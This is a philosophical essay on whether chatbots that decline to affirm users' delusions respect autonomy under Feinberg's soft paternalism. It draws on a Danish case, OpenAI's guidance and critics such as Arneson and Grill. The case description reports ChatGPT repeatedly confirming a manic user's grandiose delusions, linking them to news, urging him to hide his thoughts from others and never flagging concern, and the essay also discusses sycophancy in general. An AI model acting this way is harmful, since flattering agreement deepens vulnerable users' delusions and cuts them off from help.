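# Soft paternalism and chatbots that decline to validate delusions

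## The problem: a delusional user, an agreeable chatbot and the liberal case against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Liberal philosophers have mostly opposed it for competent adults. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg allowed one exception, which he called soft paternalism. Under this principle, a liberal may protect people from their own harmful choices when those choices are substantially non-voluntary. In the last few years, psychiatrists have described a new kind of case to which the principle might apply, in which people developed delusions during long conversations with AI chatbots that agreed with nearly everything they wrote. At least one large developer, OpenAI, now trains ChatGPT to withhold that agreement. The question is whether a chatbot that does so stays within Feinberg's limit.

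### A case from Denmark

In August 2026 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and the psychiatrist who had treated the patient reported the case of a man in his twenties. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he did not use drugs. He had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. He was under a good deal of strain, with a master's thesis to finish, a close relative dying, both parents recently diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury that kept him from exercising.

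He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and for the thesis. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*. He began writing to the chatbot much more, and over the next four weeks he developed a system of delusions in the correspondence. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots in a force as old as the universe. He believed that through it he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT confirmed these ideas, tied them to events in the news and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him.

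His family had noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, on a trip during which he was elated, talkative and worried about the state of the world. He saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve a little, but then got worse. He sensed that something major was about to happen on the markets and spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. A few days later he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, because he believed they were calling on him through the media. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department that day.

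He agreed to enter a closed ward but soon wanted to leave. The doctors detained him under the Danish Mental Health Act and injected a sedative against his will. On the ward he kept writing to ChatGPT, and it kept confirming that his ideas were real. The delusions weakened over the following days, and on the fifth day he left at his own request, though the staff urged him to stay. They thought he was no longer psychotic. Months later he told them that he had still been psychotic and had known what to do and say to get discharged. He never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. Three weeks after discharge he had no delusions and understood that he had been ill, and at seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

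ChatGPT's role came out late. He had mentioned it on arrival, but nobody pursued it. About six months after his discharge, he read an article in *Weekendavisen* on chatbots and delusions, whose author had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he got in touch. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log. It showed the doctors how grandiose his ideas had been, which they had not seen when they examined him in person, and they settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. They found no sign in the log that ChatGPT had ever flagged his state as a concern.

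It is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the illness. The man is certain that it would never have happened without ChatGPT. Østergaard and his co-author agree, though they grant that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Their view calls for some caution because Østergaard had already predicted such cases in a 2023 editorial. A single case also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the strain the man was under. But whether or not ChatGPT caused the illness, the ethical question arises when an adult with no diagnosis brings his ideas to a chatbot and it affirms them at every stage, including when he is on a locked ward.

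### Delusion, sycophancy and validation

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. This sets delusions apart from ordinary false beliefs, since most people can be argued out of at least some of those. The Danish man had delusions of grandeur, which concern one's own special powers or importance, and delusions of reference, in which a person believes that neutral events, such as a news broadcast, carry a message meant for them.

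AI-associated delusions are delusions that arise or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases in which conversations with a chatbot appear to amplify psychotic thinking, for instance by validating persecutory or grandiose ideas. *Playing with the dials of belief* (August 2026) gives a slightly stronger definition, in which the user and the system construct the false belief together, often without the other symptoms of a psychotic disorder.

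The press prefers "AI psychosis". In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out that this is not a formal diagnosis, and that the reported cases involve delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. They also warn that the influence may run in both directions, since people who are already becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. The evidence so far is largely press accounts and case reports, with some early clinical data, including a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with harmful effects from chatbot use. Flathers and colleagues, whose typology is summarised in *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), sort the cases by the chatbot's role. It may be the catalyst of a new delusion, the amplifier of an existing one, a co-author of the story, or the object of the delusion. Østergaard presents the Danish man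 as a catalyst case, though ChatGPT plainly co-wrote the story too.

Such cases are a tiny share of all use, but they can still involve many people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 people a week. OpenAI stresses that events this rare are hard to measure, and "possible signs" is a loose category.

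Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It comes at least partly from training, because developers adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like answers that take their side. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than other people did, even in potentially harmful situations. Østergaard describes the danger for someone prone to psychosis in *Chatbots and delusions*. The user introduces a slightly odd thought, the chatbot supports it, the next thought is a little odder, and after enough rounds the result may be an outright delusion. He suspects that mania works differently, and that the main trouble there is a chatbot that feeds the user's high mood, keeps pace with racing thoughts and deprives the user of sleep. Since the Danish man's final diagnosis was mania, both processes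 may have been at work in him.

Clinicians use "validation" in a sense of their own. In guidance from NHS Scotland, to validate a patient is to listen, reflect back accurately what they feel and think, and acknowledge it as understandable given their situation and history. Under this guidance, validation need not imply approval, and staff should accept a patient's beliefs and emotions while questioning where they come from and what follows from them. A nurse can do this for a frightened man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him without agreeing that they are.

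Here, validating a belief has the narrow meaning of affirming that it is true or well founded. Acknowledging the feelings that go with the belief is a separate act. A chatbot declines to validate a belief when it withholds that affirmation, whether or not it also states disagreement. This matches clinical practice, in which psychological treatment balances support with gentle confrontation. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes it as clinically inappropriate to "collude with delusions".

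OpenAI published an example of how it wants its models to respond to a user who thinks that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply thanks the user for speaking up, acknowledges how frightened and stressed they are, and states flatly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers some calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. Someone might accept the chatbot's refusal to agree but object to it contradicting the belief and trying to steer the user towards help.

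### Why a liberal might object

The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to stop him from harming other people. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." If your friend is about to do something foolish, Mill allows you to remonstrate with him, reason with him, persuade him or beg him, but not to compel him or make him suffer for going ahead. Whether Mill's objection applies to a chatbot that refuses to agree with a user depends largely on whether the refusal is more like persuasion or more like compulsion or punishment.

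Mill also drew the protected area very widely. It begins with the inner life, where he demanded "absolute freedom of opinion and sentiment on all subjects". He called each person "the proper guardian of his own health", expressly including mental and spiritual health. He feared the pressure of prevailing opinion at least as much as the law, because it reaches further into the details of life and is harder to escape. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult in private, and that one company trains to treat certain beliefs as unfounded, comes uncomfortably close to what he feared.

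Philosophers now usually define paternalism by a set of conditions, and Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes three. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy (roughly, their ability to run their own life), is done without their consent, and is done only because the person doing it believes it will be good for them. These conditions cover omissions, and declining to validate a delusion is an omission. They also cover private parties, at least for what Dworkin calls a broad paternalist, who is concerned with the conduct of individuals and institutions as well as state coercion.

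Kantians hold that we must always respect other people as rational agents, so they think overriding an adult's decision for her own good is wrong even when the decision is bad. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, traces the word to the Latin for father and explains that the paternalist treats another person like a child and assumes that his own judgment is wiser.

On the liberal view, adults may believe what they like and discuss it with whomever they like. A cautious developer could class religious visions, private theories of physics or the conviction that one has a mission in life as ungrounded. A chatbot that assesses such beliefs and adjusts its answers for the believer's own good looks like a guardian whom nobody appointed. Whoever decides which people are mature enough for liberty has a great deal of power over them, and Mill's own text shows how this can go wrong. He limited his principle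 to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which left out children and those who still need others to take care of them, but he also left out whole societies that he considered backward.

OpenAI has recognised the problem, at least on paper, in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, includes human agency among its underlying values. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that agency and risks "paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are about to do something stupid and then let them do it, which is close to Mill's view. Yet a year earlier OpenAI had told its models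 to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. To follow that instruction, a model has to judge which beliefs are ungrounded and which users may be unwell.

### The argument in five premises

A liberal can try to defend the chatbot by arguing that declining to validate a delusion is, at worst, soft paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes this as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary.

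1. Interfering with a harmful self-regarding choice is compatible with autonomy if the choice is substantially non-voluntary.
2. Declining to validate is at most an interference of that kind.
3. The delusional user's choice is substantially non-voluntary.
4. Validation harms the user, and declining to validate prevents some of the harm.
5. The chatbot has enough evidence that the user's choice is substantially non-voluntary, and that validation would do harm.

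If all five hold, a chatbot that declines to validate a user's delusion respects that user's autonomy, and the liberal has no grounds to object.

A self-regarding choice is one whose direct effects fall on the chooser. Some AI-associated delusions have ended in violence against other people; Olisaeloka and colleagues mention a man who allegedly killed his mother and then himself. Mill's principle already allows interference to prevent that sort of harm, so the argument concerns users who mainly endanger themselves. Voluntariness is the degree to which a choice is informed, uncoerced, calm and competently reasoned. A choice is substantially non-voluntary when it is less voluntary than its stakes require. The same confused state of mind might therefore be good enough for buying a hat but far too poor for giving away a house.

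It is less obvious which choice the argument is about. Nobody chooses to have a delusion, but the Danish man did choose to keep taking his ideas to ChatGPT for confirmation, and later to act on them at the parliament and in his messages to politicians. "The user's choice" covers both seeking affirmation and acting on the belief, which may differ in how voluntary and how harmful they are.

The words "at most" in premise 2 allow that declining to agree with someone may not be interference at all. If it isn't, the chatbot doesn't need Feinberg's justification for interfering, and the user's state of mind matters much less. If it is, the argument depends on premises 3 and 5, and one can be true when the other is false. A user's choice may be far from voluntary while the chatbot has no good evidence of this, as when someone mentions a strange belief once, in passing, in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

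## Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism

The first premise allows interference with a harmful self-regarding choice if that choice is substantially non-voluntary. Feinberg first defended it in the article *Legal Paternalism* (1971), which he reprinted in his textbook *Social Philosophy*. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the third of four volumes on what conduct a state may make criminal, he kept the principle but changed his mind about how voluntary a choice has to be before others must leave it alone.

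Feinberg began with a conflict between two common beliefs. Hardly anyone wants the state to treat adults like children. Yet most people would keep the rules that a victim's consent is no defence to a charge of killing or maiming him, that courts will not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, and that any bystander may use reasonable force to stop a suicide. The obvious reason for keeping these rules is that they protect people from themselves, but anyone who accepts that reason has to explain why the state should not also ban whiskey, cigarettes and fried food. Feinberg wanted a principle that would let a liberal keep the sensible rules without accepting such bans.

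### Whose choice it is

A hard paternalist thinks that protecting competent adults from the harmful results of their own choices is a good reason for a law, even when those choices are fully voluntary. A soft paternalist accepts this reason only when the choices are substantially non-voluntary. If it is unclear whether they are, he will step in for as long as it takes to find out.

Suppose a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs goes into a frenzy and grabs a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg thought that adults may end their own lives if they harm nobody else by it, but he would still take the knife away, because the man's desire to die comes from the drug and he has not really decided to die. Mill's principle already allows us to protect people from other people's choices. Feinberg argued that a person's own non-voluntary choice is just as alien to him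 as someone else's, since it is the genuine choice "of no one at all".

Feinberg did not think soft paternalism was really paternalism. He would have preferred to call it "soft anti-paternalism" and kept the usual name only because he feared a new one would confuse people. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp had gone further and argued that it is just the principle of preventing harm to others. Feinberg agreed about two-party cases, where someone else does the harm with the person's apparent consent. But when a man is about to hurt himself, there is no second person to restrain or arrest, so liberals need a separate principle for such cases.

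The rest of the doctrine depends on what Feinberg called personal sovereignty, the right to decide matters that belong to one's own life. He modelled it on the sovereignty of nations and took it to be all or nothing. Gerald Dworkin had suggested that a large gain in safety can outweigh the trivial interference of making motorcyclists wear helmets. Feinberg replied that no interference with sovereignty is trivial, and that some riders hate the helmet as a symbol of the fussy prudence they ride to escape. So once a self-regarding choice is voluntary enough, the good that others could do by overriding it has no weight, at least as a reason for criminal law, which was his subject.

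### What makes a choice less voluntary

In the 1971 article, Feinberg listed neurotic compulsion, misinformation, excitement or impulsiveness, clouded judgment (from alcohol, for instance), and immature or defective powers of reasoning. The more any of these affects a choice, the less voluntary it is. At the bottom of the scale are cases in which the person does not choose at all, as when an explosion knocks him over. Feinberg also put there the man who chooses to salt his scrambled eggs but sprinkles arsenic on them because he thinks it is salt.

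Feinberg's 1986 list is longer. A perfectly voluntary chooser is competent, which rules out infants, people in a coma and anyone "deluded, disoriented, irrational". He is free from coercion, including the pressure that a hard bargainer can put on someone in a weak position, and from subtler manipulation such as hypnosis or subliminal suggestion. He is not ignorant or mistaken about his circumstances or the likely results of his options. Nor is his judgment temporarily distorted by impulse, exhaustion, agitation, drunkenness, pain, lack of time, strong passion, or a mood such as depression or mania.

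Delusion and mania are both on the list, but this doesn't settle the argument about chatbots, because Feinberg did not think that any item makes a choice non-voluntary for every purpose. If pain always did so, nobody could voluntarily take an aspirin for a headache. If a false belief about the consequences always did so, every losing bet would be non-voluntary. A person may angrily stop doing favours for someone who has wronged him without our doubting that he meant it. Boxing judges have to decide within sixty seconds, yet their decisions can still be voluntary. Feinberg suspected that few readers could remember many choices of their own that fully met every condition.

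Feinberg also borrowed Aristotle's distinction between choosing in ignorance and choosing because of ignorance. If someone would have chosen the same way knowing all the facts, the choice is still his own despite his ignorance. We treat ignorance as undermining a choice only because we usually can't tell whether it made the difference. Similarly, two parties with unequal bargaining power may reach an agreement that the inequality did not cause. So the presence of one of the listed conditions undermines a person's choice only if it explains that choice.

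### How voluntary is voluntary enough

Feinberg's original standard came from Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice, which takes time, information, a clear head and highly developed powers of reasoning. By 1986 he had given it up as far too demanding, because so few choices would meet it that a soft paternalist could interfere almost as often as a hard one. Aristotle's definition of a voluntary action is too broad. It excludes little more than physical compulsion and ignorance of the circumstances, so drunkards, infants and men in a rage can all act voluntarily.

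Feinberg proposed a variable standard, under which the graver and more probable the harm a person risks, the more voluntary his choice must be before others have to let him go ahead. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on his toast in the belief that it is strawberry, you have no business grabbing his arm. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, you must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. You may warn a drunk who is about to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he takes for a deep, warm pool, but you may not hold him back. If he is about to jump into a stream deep enough to drown in, you should stop him and question him until you know whether he understands the danger. A one-in-five chance of serious injury likewise calls for less voluntariness than an even chance.

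The standard of voluntariness rises further when a harm is irreversible, because nobody can correct a mistake about whether the choice was voluntary once the harm is done. Death is the plainest case, but Feinberg's most detailed example is heroin. Someone who believes that the drug is not addictive, or won't be in his case, falls well short of the standard. So does someone who knows it is addictive but wrongly thinks he can settle at a moderate dose for life, as people do with caffeine. A third person may know all the facts but have only a dim, intellectual awareness of them. Feinberg suggested that he talk to some advanced addicts. If he still wants the drug once he fully appreciates the danger, his choice is voluntary even by the higher standard.

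The two rules can conflict. For an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness, death may do little harm, which lowers the standard, but it is still irreversible, which raises it. Feinberg concluded that such a patient may choose to die under a lower standard than a depressed young person, but that the standard can't fall below a certain minimum for either.

The standard also depends on which circumstances are taken as given. Feinberg imagined a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut it to ten if he takes part in a dangerous medical experiment for a year, and he agrees. Compared with the choices of free people, his consent is hardly voluntary, because the prospect of forty more years in prison puts almost as much pressure on him as a gunman's threat. But if his imprisonment is taken as given, his consent may be perfectly good,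 provided that nobody drugged him, threatened him or lied to him about the danger. Feinberg held that the right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

### The bridge, the axe and drug X

The best-known example of justified interference in this literature is Mill's. A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize him and turn him back without infringing his liberty, because liberty means being able to do what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man still wants to cross after being warned, the official must let him. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly, who may be stopped even after a warning.

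Feinberg concluded from this that intervention requires danger as well as non-voluntariness. A drunk or mentally ill person walking home along a safe street may be making a choice that is far from voluntary, but nobody has reason to stop him. Such choices also deserve protection from interference, unless there is good reason to think them dangerous.

Mill's official also acts without knowing whether the man on the bridge wants to drown. He presumes that the man does not, because most people do not, and Feinberg built this kind of presumption into a general rule. Suppose that a policeman sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may stop him by force, because people in their right minds almost never choose to do such a thing. This statistical reason shows only that Doe's choice is probably not his own, so the presumption has to be rebuttable. The interference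 may last only until an official tribunal has decided whether the choice is his own. If the evidence showed that Doe was calm, competent and free and still wanted to lose his hand, the tribunal would have to let him go ahead.

In 1971 Feinberg wrote that Doe would have to prove his own competence, then wondered in the next sentence whether that was too much to ask. By 1986 he had decided that the presumption does not put the burden of proof on Doe, since making him prove his competence would be "a dubious compliment" to his autonomy. The tribunal must instead collect evidence from every available source, including Doe's testimony. The graver the harm and the stronger the presumption, the more careful the procedure and the stricter the standard of evidence must be. But the degree of voluntariness that Doe needs rises only with the stakes, not with the presumption.

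Feinberg combines these ideas in an example in which Richard Roe asks Dr Doe to prescribe drug X, and Dr Doe refuses because it will damage Roe's health. Feinberg gives three versions of Roe's reply.

Roe may say that the doctor is mistaken and the drug is harmless. In that case the state backs the doctor, because whether the drug is harmful is a technical question on which there are experts. Roe doesn't believe the drug is harmful, so he has not chosen to take a harmful drug, and stopping him protects him from his own ignorance.

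Roe may say that he wants to be harmed. He has his facts right, but the great majority of people who want injury for its own sake are not choosing voluntarily, so it is reasonable to presume that Roe isn't either. If there is no further sign of derangement, illness, severe depression or agitation, and Roe can convince an objective panel that his choice is voluntary, which Feinberg thought unlikely, the state may no longer restrain him.

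Or Roe may say that he expects enough pleasure from the drug to make the damage worthwhile. Feinberg found this the most troublesome reply. Roe may have a well-considered philosophy in which a short, intensely pleasant life is better than a long, dull one, and a state with the power to declare such a philosophy sick would be bound to misuse that power. The answer depends on the drug. If it gives an hour of mild euphoria and then a quick, painful death, the choice is so bad that we should presume Roe is not himself. If it resembles tobacco, which may cause cancer after twenty or thirty years, we can't presume this, because plenty of normal people accept such risks. The state may keep confronting smokers with the ugly medical facts, and perhaps even tax them, but it may not forbid them to smoke.

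Roe's replies show the difference between mistakes about the facts and unusual values. A patient has chosen a drug's effects if he knows what they are, even if he weighs them differently, but not if he is wrong about them. The distinction is easy to apply here because doctors can establish what the drug does. It would be much harder to apply if Roe had said that God told him to take it.

### Unwise choices

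Feinberg's tribunal may ask only whether a choice is the person's own, not whether it is wise. Feinberg took care to separate these questions because they are easy to confuse. People can be rash, perverse or self-indulgent and still act voluntarily, if that is how one would expect them to act. When we call someone's risk unreasonable, we may simply be unable to believe that he ranks his goals so differently from us. But if he doesn't know about a safer way to the same goal, his choice is less voluntary than it seemed, and we should tell him. If he still prefers the dangerous way, a soft paternalist has to let him take it.

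Still, Feinberg knowingly left the separation between voluntariness and wisdom incomplete. If a person's preferences seem bizarre enough, they may raise the suspicion that he is insane, and insanity makes any dangerous choice non-voluntary. The presumption about the man with the axe works in the same way, since we suspect him because of what he is about to do. It is legitimate to use a choice as evidence like this, but only if other evidence could count against the suspicion. Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012) points out that if we keep calling a choice involuntary purely because of its bad results, whatever the person's state of mind, we are imposing our own standards of reasonableness on him. A diagnosis based only on the strangeness of someone's belief would have this fault.

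### Attacks from both sides

The first premise needs only part of Feinberg's doctrine, since it leaves open whether we may also interfere with voluntary choices. Hard paternalists agree that we may interfere with non-voluntary choices, but disagree with Feinberg about protecting voluntary ones. Hard antipaternalists must reject the premise, because they hold that nobody may override a competent adult's uncoerced choice if it wrongs no one else, even when it is ignorant, confused or impulsive.

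In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson does not hold the view that personal sovereignty protects even deluded or rash choices, but he thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly. Feinberg models personal sovereignty on national sovereignty, and Arneson points out that a nation has the right to mismanage its affairs, even to base its policies on "dreams and delusions". Nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government was acting on demonstrably false theories. If sovereignty protects a nation's deluded choices, it is hard to see why it should not protect a person's. Arneson adds that people often identify with their rashness. Someone who impulsively races his car on a foggy, winding road may be acting entirely in character, and he may resent anyone who tries to stop him.

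Feinberg has an answer about the driver, because he accepted that conduct in character is voluntary even when it is foolish. This is a little awkward for him, since he also listed impulsiveness among the things that lower voluntariness, and he never fully settled which matters more. The national analogy seems weaker than it looks. We object to invading Mexico partly because invasions kill people, last for years and usually serve the invader, and none of this applies to catching a man by the sleeve at the edge of a bridge. The hard antipaternalist must let the man walk on if there is no time to warn him, and must let a competent adult eat arsenic he mistakes for salt. Very few people who care about liberty would want others to respect theirs in this way.

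Arneson's larger complaint is that the soft paternalist has to argue against both hard antipaternalists and hard paternalists, with arguments that don't work against both. He cannot accuse the hard antipaternalist of caring too little about people's welfare, because he too would let them ruin their lives as long as they do it voluntarily. Nor can he tell the hard paternalist that self-determination is sacred, because he overrides it whenever it is confused enough. He can only appeal to the line between choices that are just voluntary enough and choices that fall just short, and Arneson doubts that voluntariness matters that much. A lucky person may have a wonderful life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale, and an unlucky one may make highly voluntary choices that all end in disaster. Arneson regards voluntary choice as a tool that should sometimes be discarded,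 and warns against making "a fetish" of it.

These two lives show that voluntary choices do not reliably lead to a good life. Feinberg could grant this, because he valued voluntariness as the mark of a choice that belongs to the person, and he can give both opponents the same answer. The man on the bridge has not chosen to fall, so stopping him does not take a choice away from him, as stopping a smoker who knows the risks would. Whether this answer is enough depends on how much one thinks it matters that a choice is the person's own when the harm is enormous. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to uphold a right no matter how much good is at stake, and *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) opens with an admission that its author was once convinced by Feinberg's case and has become less sure. But this part of the dispute concerns voluntary choices. If a delusional user's choice is not voluntary,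 Feinberg and Arneson can both accept the interference.

### The trouble with a threshold

The Swedish philosopher Kalle Grill objects to the distinction itself. In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (2010), he describes Feinberg's doctrine as one that invalidates certain reasons. Normally, the fact that an action would do someone good is a reason for it, to be weighed against others. On Feinberg's view, once a person's choice is voluntary enough, his own good no longer counts as a reason for limiting his liberty, however great that good would be.

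Grill illustrates this with a suicide that we have a chance to prevent. Respect for the person's liberty is a strong reason not to intervene, and saving a life is a much stronger reason to intervene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the liberty weighs 10 and the life 100. If the choice falls just short of the voluntariness threshold, both reasons count, and the case for intervening is stronger by 90. If it just reaches the threshold, only the liberty counts, and intervening is clearly wrong. A little more information or a slightly clearer head can move a person across the threshold. Grill doubts that we can even make sense of such a jump. The sliding scale does not remove it, because it raises or lowers the threshold with the stakes but still sets one for each choice.

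A defender of Feinberg might answer that we draw lines like this all the time. A will is either valid or invalid, although pressure on the signer comes in degrees. Grill accepts lines drawn for convenience, but he thinks it counts against a moral principle if it requires one and its rival doesn't. He offers antipaternalists a better option, in which the person's good counts for gradually less as the choice becomes more voluntary. With the same numbers, stepping in is right as long as more than a tenth of the life's weight still counts. The verdict still changes at some point, but the two sides are equal there, so the balance of reasons doesn't shift suddenly.

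This repair is attractive, and the first premise still easily holds, since a choice that is far from voluntary would leave the person's good with most of its weight. But if an interference were so slight that the liberty at stake weighed only 1, it would be right even when just over a hundredth of the life's weight still counted, and so even when the choice was almost fully voluntary. A developer who defended its chatbot in this way could justify a good deal of gentle interference, but it could no longer claim to be a soft paternalist in Feinberg's sense.

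Grill also objects that Feinberg protects the liberty of people above the threshold of voluntariness absolutely but seems to forget everyone below it. Young teenagers, people with dementia and people who are badly informed also care about running their own lives. Grill asks why adults need a principle that ignores their good altogether if we can weigh a fourteen-year-old's liberty against her good. And if liberty is so valuable for adults, it can't become worthless when a choice is slightly less voluntary.

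Feinberg does protect harmless non-voluntary choices, such as those of the drunk on his way home. For dangerous ones, a soft paternalist can accept Grill's point, since the doctrine doesn't require him to say that liberty has no value when a choice is non-voluntary, only that it no longer settles the matter. He then has to choose the mildest interference that will do. Feinberg offers some guidance when he discusses the state's old legal power to look after people who cannot look after themselves. That power allows the state to make only the decision we assume the person would make if he were of sound mind. Grill's encyclopedia article mentions a further reason for restraint, which is that many people don't want others meddling in their private lives even when they are making a mistake. This is a sensible thing to want when the harm is small.

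### Where the line falls

Some critics accept a line between soft and hard paternalism but think Feinberg drew it in the wrong place. Callahan (1986), in *Paternalism and Voluntariness*, objects that Feinberg used "nonvoluntary" and "incompetent" as if they meant the same thing. They don't, since a competent man may step onto a bridge without knowing it is rotten. The criticism fits Feinberg's early work better than *Harm to Self*, published the same year. There, incompetence is only one of five headings, and a patient with an intellectual disability can make a perfectly voluntary choice of chocolate over vanilla ice cream. The criticism is still a useful warning that someone competent in most respects may have one false belief that makes a particular choice non-voluntary, and that this doesn't entitle anyone to take over the rest of his life.

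Grill gives a harder version of the bridge example, in which the walker is calm, intelligent, mature and well informed about the bridge's general condition, but misjudges whether it will hold him. Grill thinks this choice is very voluntary, so a fixed threshold of voluntariness could oblige us to let the man die. He grants that Feinberg's sliding scale avoids this result, because the risk is so great that we may stop him even though his choice is very voluntary. But he thinks the problem comes back in other cases, where a choice is voluntary enough for its risk and a tiny lapse can still end in disaster. Feinberg could raise the standard again to catch such lapses, but the more readily we treat small errors as disqualifying, the more of other people's choices we may override.

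In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), the American legal scholar Thaddeus Pope calls soft paternalism morally uncontroversial and says the interesting questions concern the hard kind. He also says that some writers blur the two on purpose. In his dissertation, he argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism until it covered restrictions that are really hard paternalism. On this view, the doctrine looks acceptable because the awkward cases have been reclassified as soft. *Mill versus Paternalism* makes a related criticism, calling Feinberg's principle a "very severe hedging" of the absolute ban on paternalism that Mill intended.

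The hunting laws that Arneson discusses show how soft paternalism can be stretched. Some places require anyone who enters the woods during hunting season to wear bright red, though a few people would voluntarily go without for the thrill. Feinberg defends the rule because it protects others who would thoughtlessly wear brown and get shot. Their risk is not voluntary, and he treats the limit on thrill-seekers as an unintended side effect. Arneson is not persuaded. He imagines that everyone knows the danger, so nobody wears brown by mistake, and finds that he would still want the law. He takes this to show that the real reason for it was always to protect people from their own folly.

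Feinberg can reply that in the imagined case the law should be repealed. But a single rule for a large and mixed population will always restrict some people whose choices are voluntary. His defence of the actual law implies, as he seems to accept, that whether such a rule still counts as soft paternalism depends on how many of these people there are, how much the rule burdens them, and whether a more flexible rule could spare them without unacceptable drawbacks.

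## Is declining to validate an interference with choice?

Feinberg's principle governs interference, so a company needs it only if its chatbot interferes with a user's choices. Suppose that when the Danish man first wrote about the Herd, ChatGPT had replied that it knew of no such movement and could not confirm that he belonged to one. He could still have believed in the Herd, kept writing about it, walked to the parliament and contacted the politicians. He would have lost only a reply he wanted. That hardly looks like interference, but it is harder to say the same of a chatbot that, for example, locks his account or alerts his family.

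### Dworkin's three conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone without their consent and only for their own good. Each of these conditions is awkward to apply to a chatbot.

Dworkin's last condition concerns what the interfering party believes. Whether a chatbot believes anything is a separate problem, and we can look instead at the company that trained it. But companies usually act for several reasons at once. OpenAI may not want ChatGPT to confirm delusions both because this could harm users and because it fears lawsuits. Dworkin's definition requires the other person's good to be the only reason, so a company that also feared lawsuits would not count as paternalistic. That seems to exempt companies too easily, and Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong. A fairer test is whether the company would still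 have its chatbot withhold agreement if it did not think this was good for the user.

Consent is rarely clear either. Dworkin points out that a person may neither consent nor object, for instance because he does not know what the other party is doing. Most chatbot users are in this position, since they don't know how the company trained the model to answer them, and accepting the terms of service hardly changes that. A few users could give real consent. A woman with bipolar disorder might, while she is well, ask her chatbot not to play along if she ever starts writing about having special powers. If the chatbot later refused to agree with her, it would be following her own instructions. On Feinberg's view, as Arneson explains it, she has the authority to bind her later self.

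Dworkin calls the condition about interference the trickiest. His clear cases include threatening bodily force, lying, withholding information that a person has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions. He finds two other cases doubtful. In the first, a father who doubts that one child can manage money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to interfere with that child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy. In the second, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves open whether she limits his liberty.

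Declining to agree looks most like the bequest case. The father and the company each withhold something that was theirs to give because they doubt the other person's judgment. The pills case is closer to the more drastic things a company can do, because the husband could have taken the pills if his wife had not acted.

### Nobody owes anyone agreement

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that we may avoid a person we think badly of, though he thought we should not make a show of it. Mill accepted that the person may suffer a good deal as a result, as long as the suffering follows naturally from other people's use of their own freedom and nobody inflicts it as punishment. If Mill lets us avoid someone entirely, he must also let us disagree with that person.

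Being free to ask a question does not give you a right to a particular answer. If you ask your brother to agree that your neighbours are poisoning you and he won't, you may feel abandoned, but he has not interfered with your freedom. What he asserts is up to him, and forcing him to agree would put his liberty at risk. A company can make a similar argument about what its product tells millions of people.

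In his original 1972 essay on paternalism, Dworkin set aside measures that people defend on paternalistic grounds but that do not interfere with anyone's liberty. One is a subsidy in kind, such as food, given for fear that the recipients would spend cash on other things. Another is a basic car insurance plan without the option of a $1,000 deductible (the part of a claim that the driver pays himself), because the drivers who would choose that option could least afford it. A chatbot that does not offer to confirm delusions is the same sort of product as this insurance plan, since it leaves something out for its users' own good.

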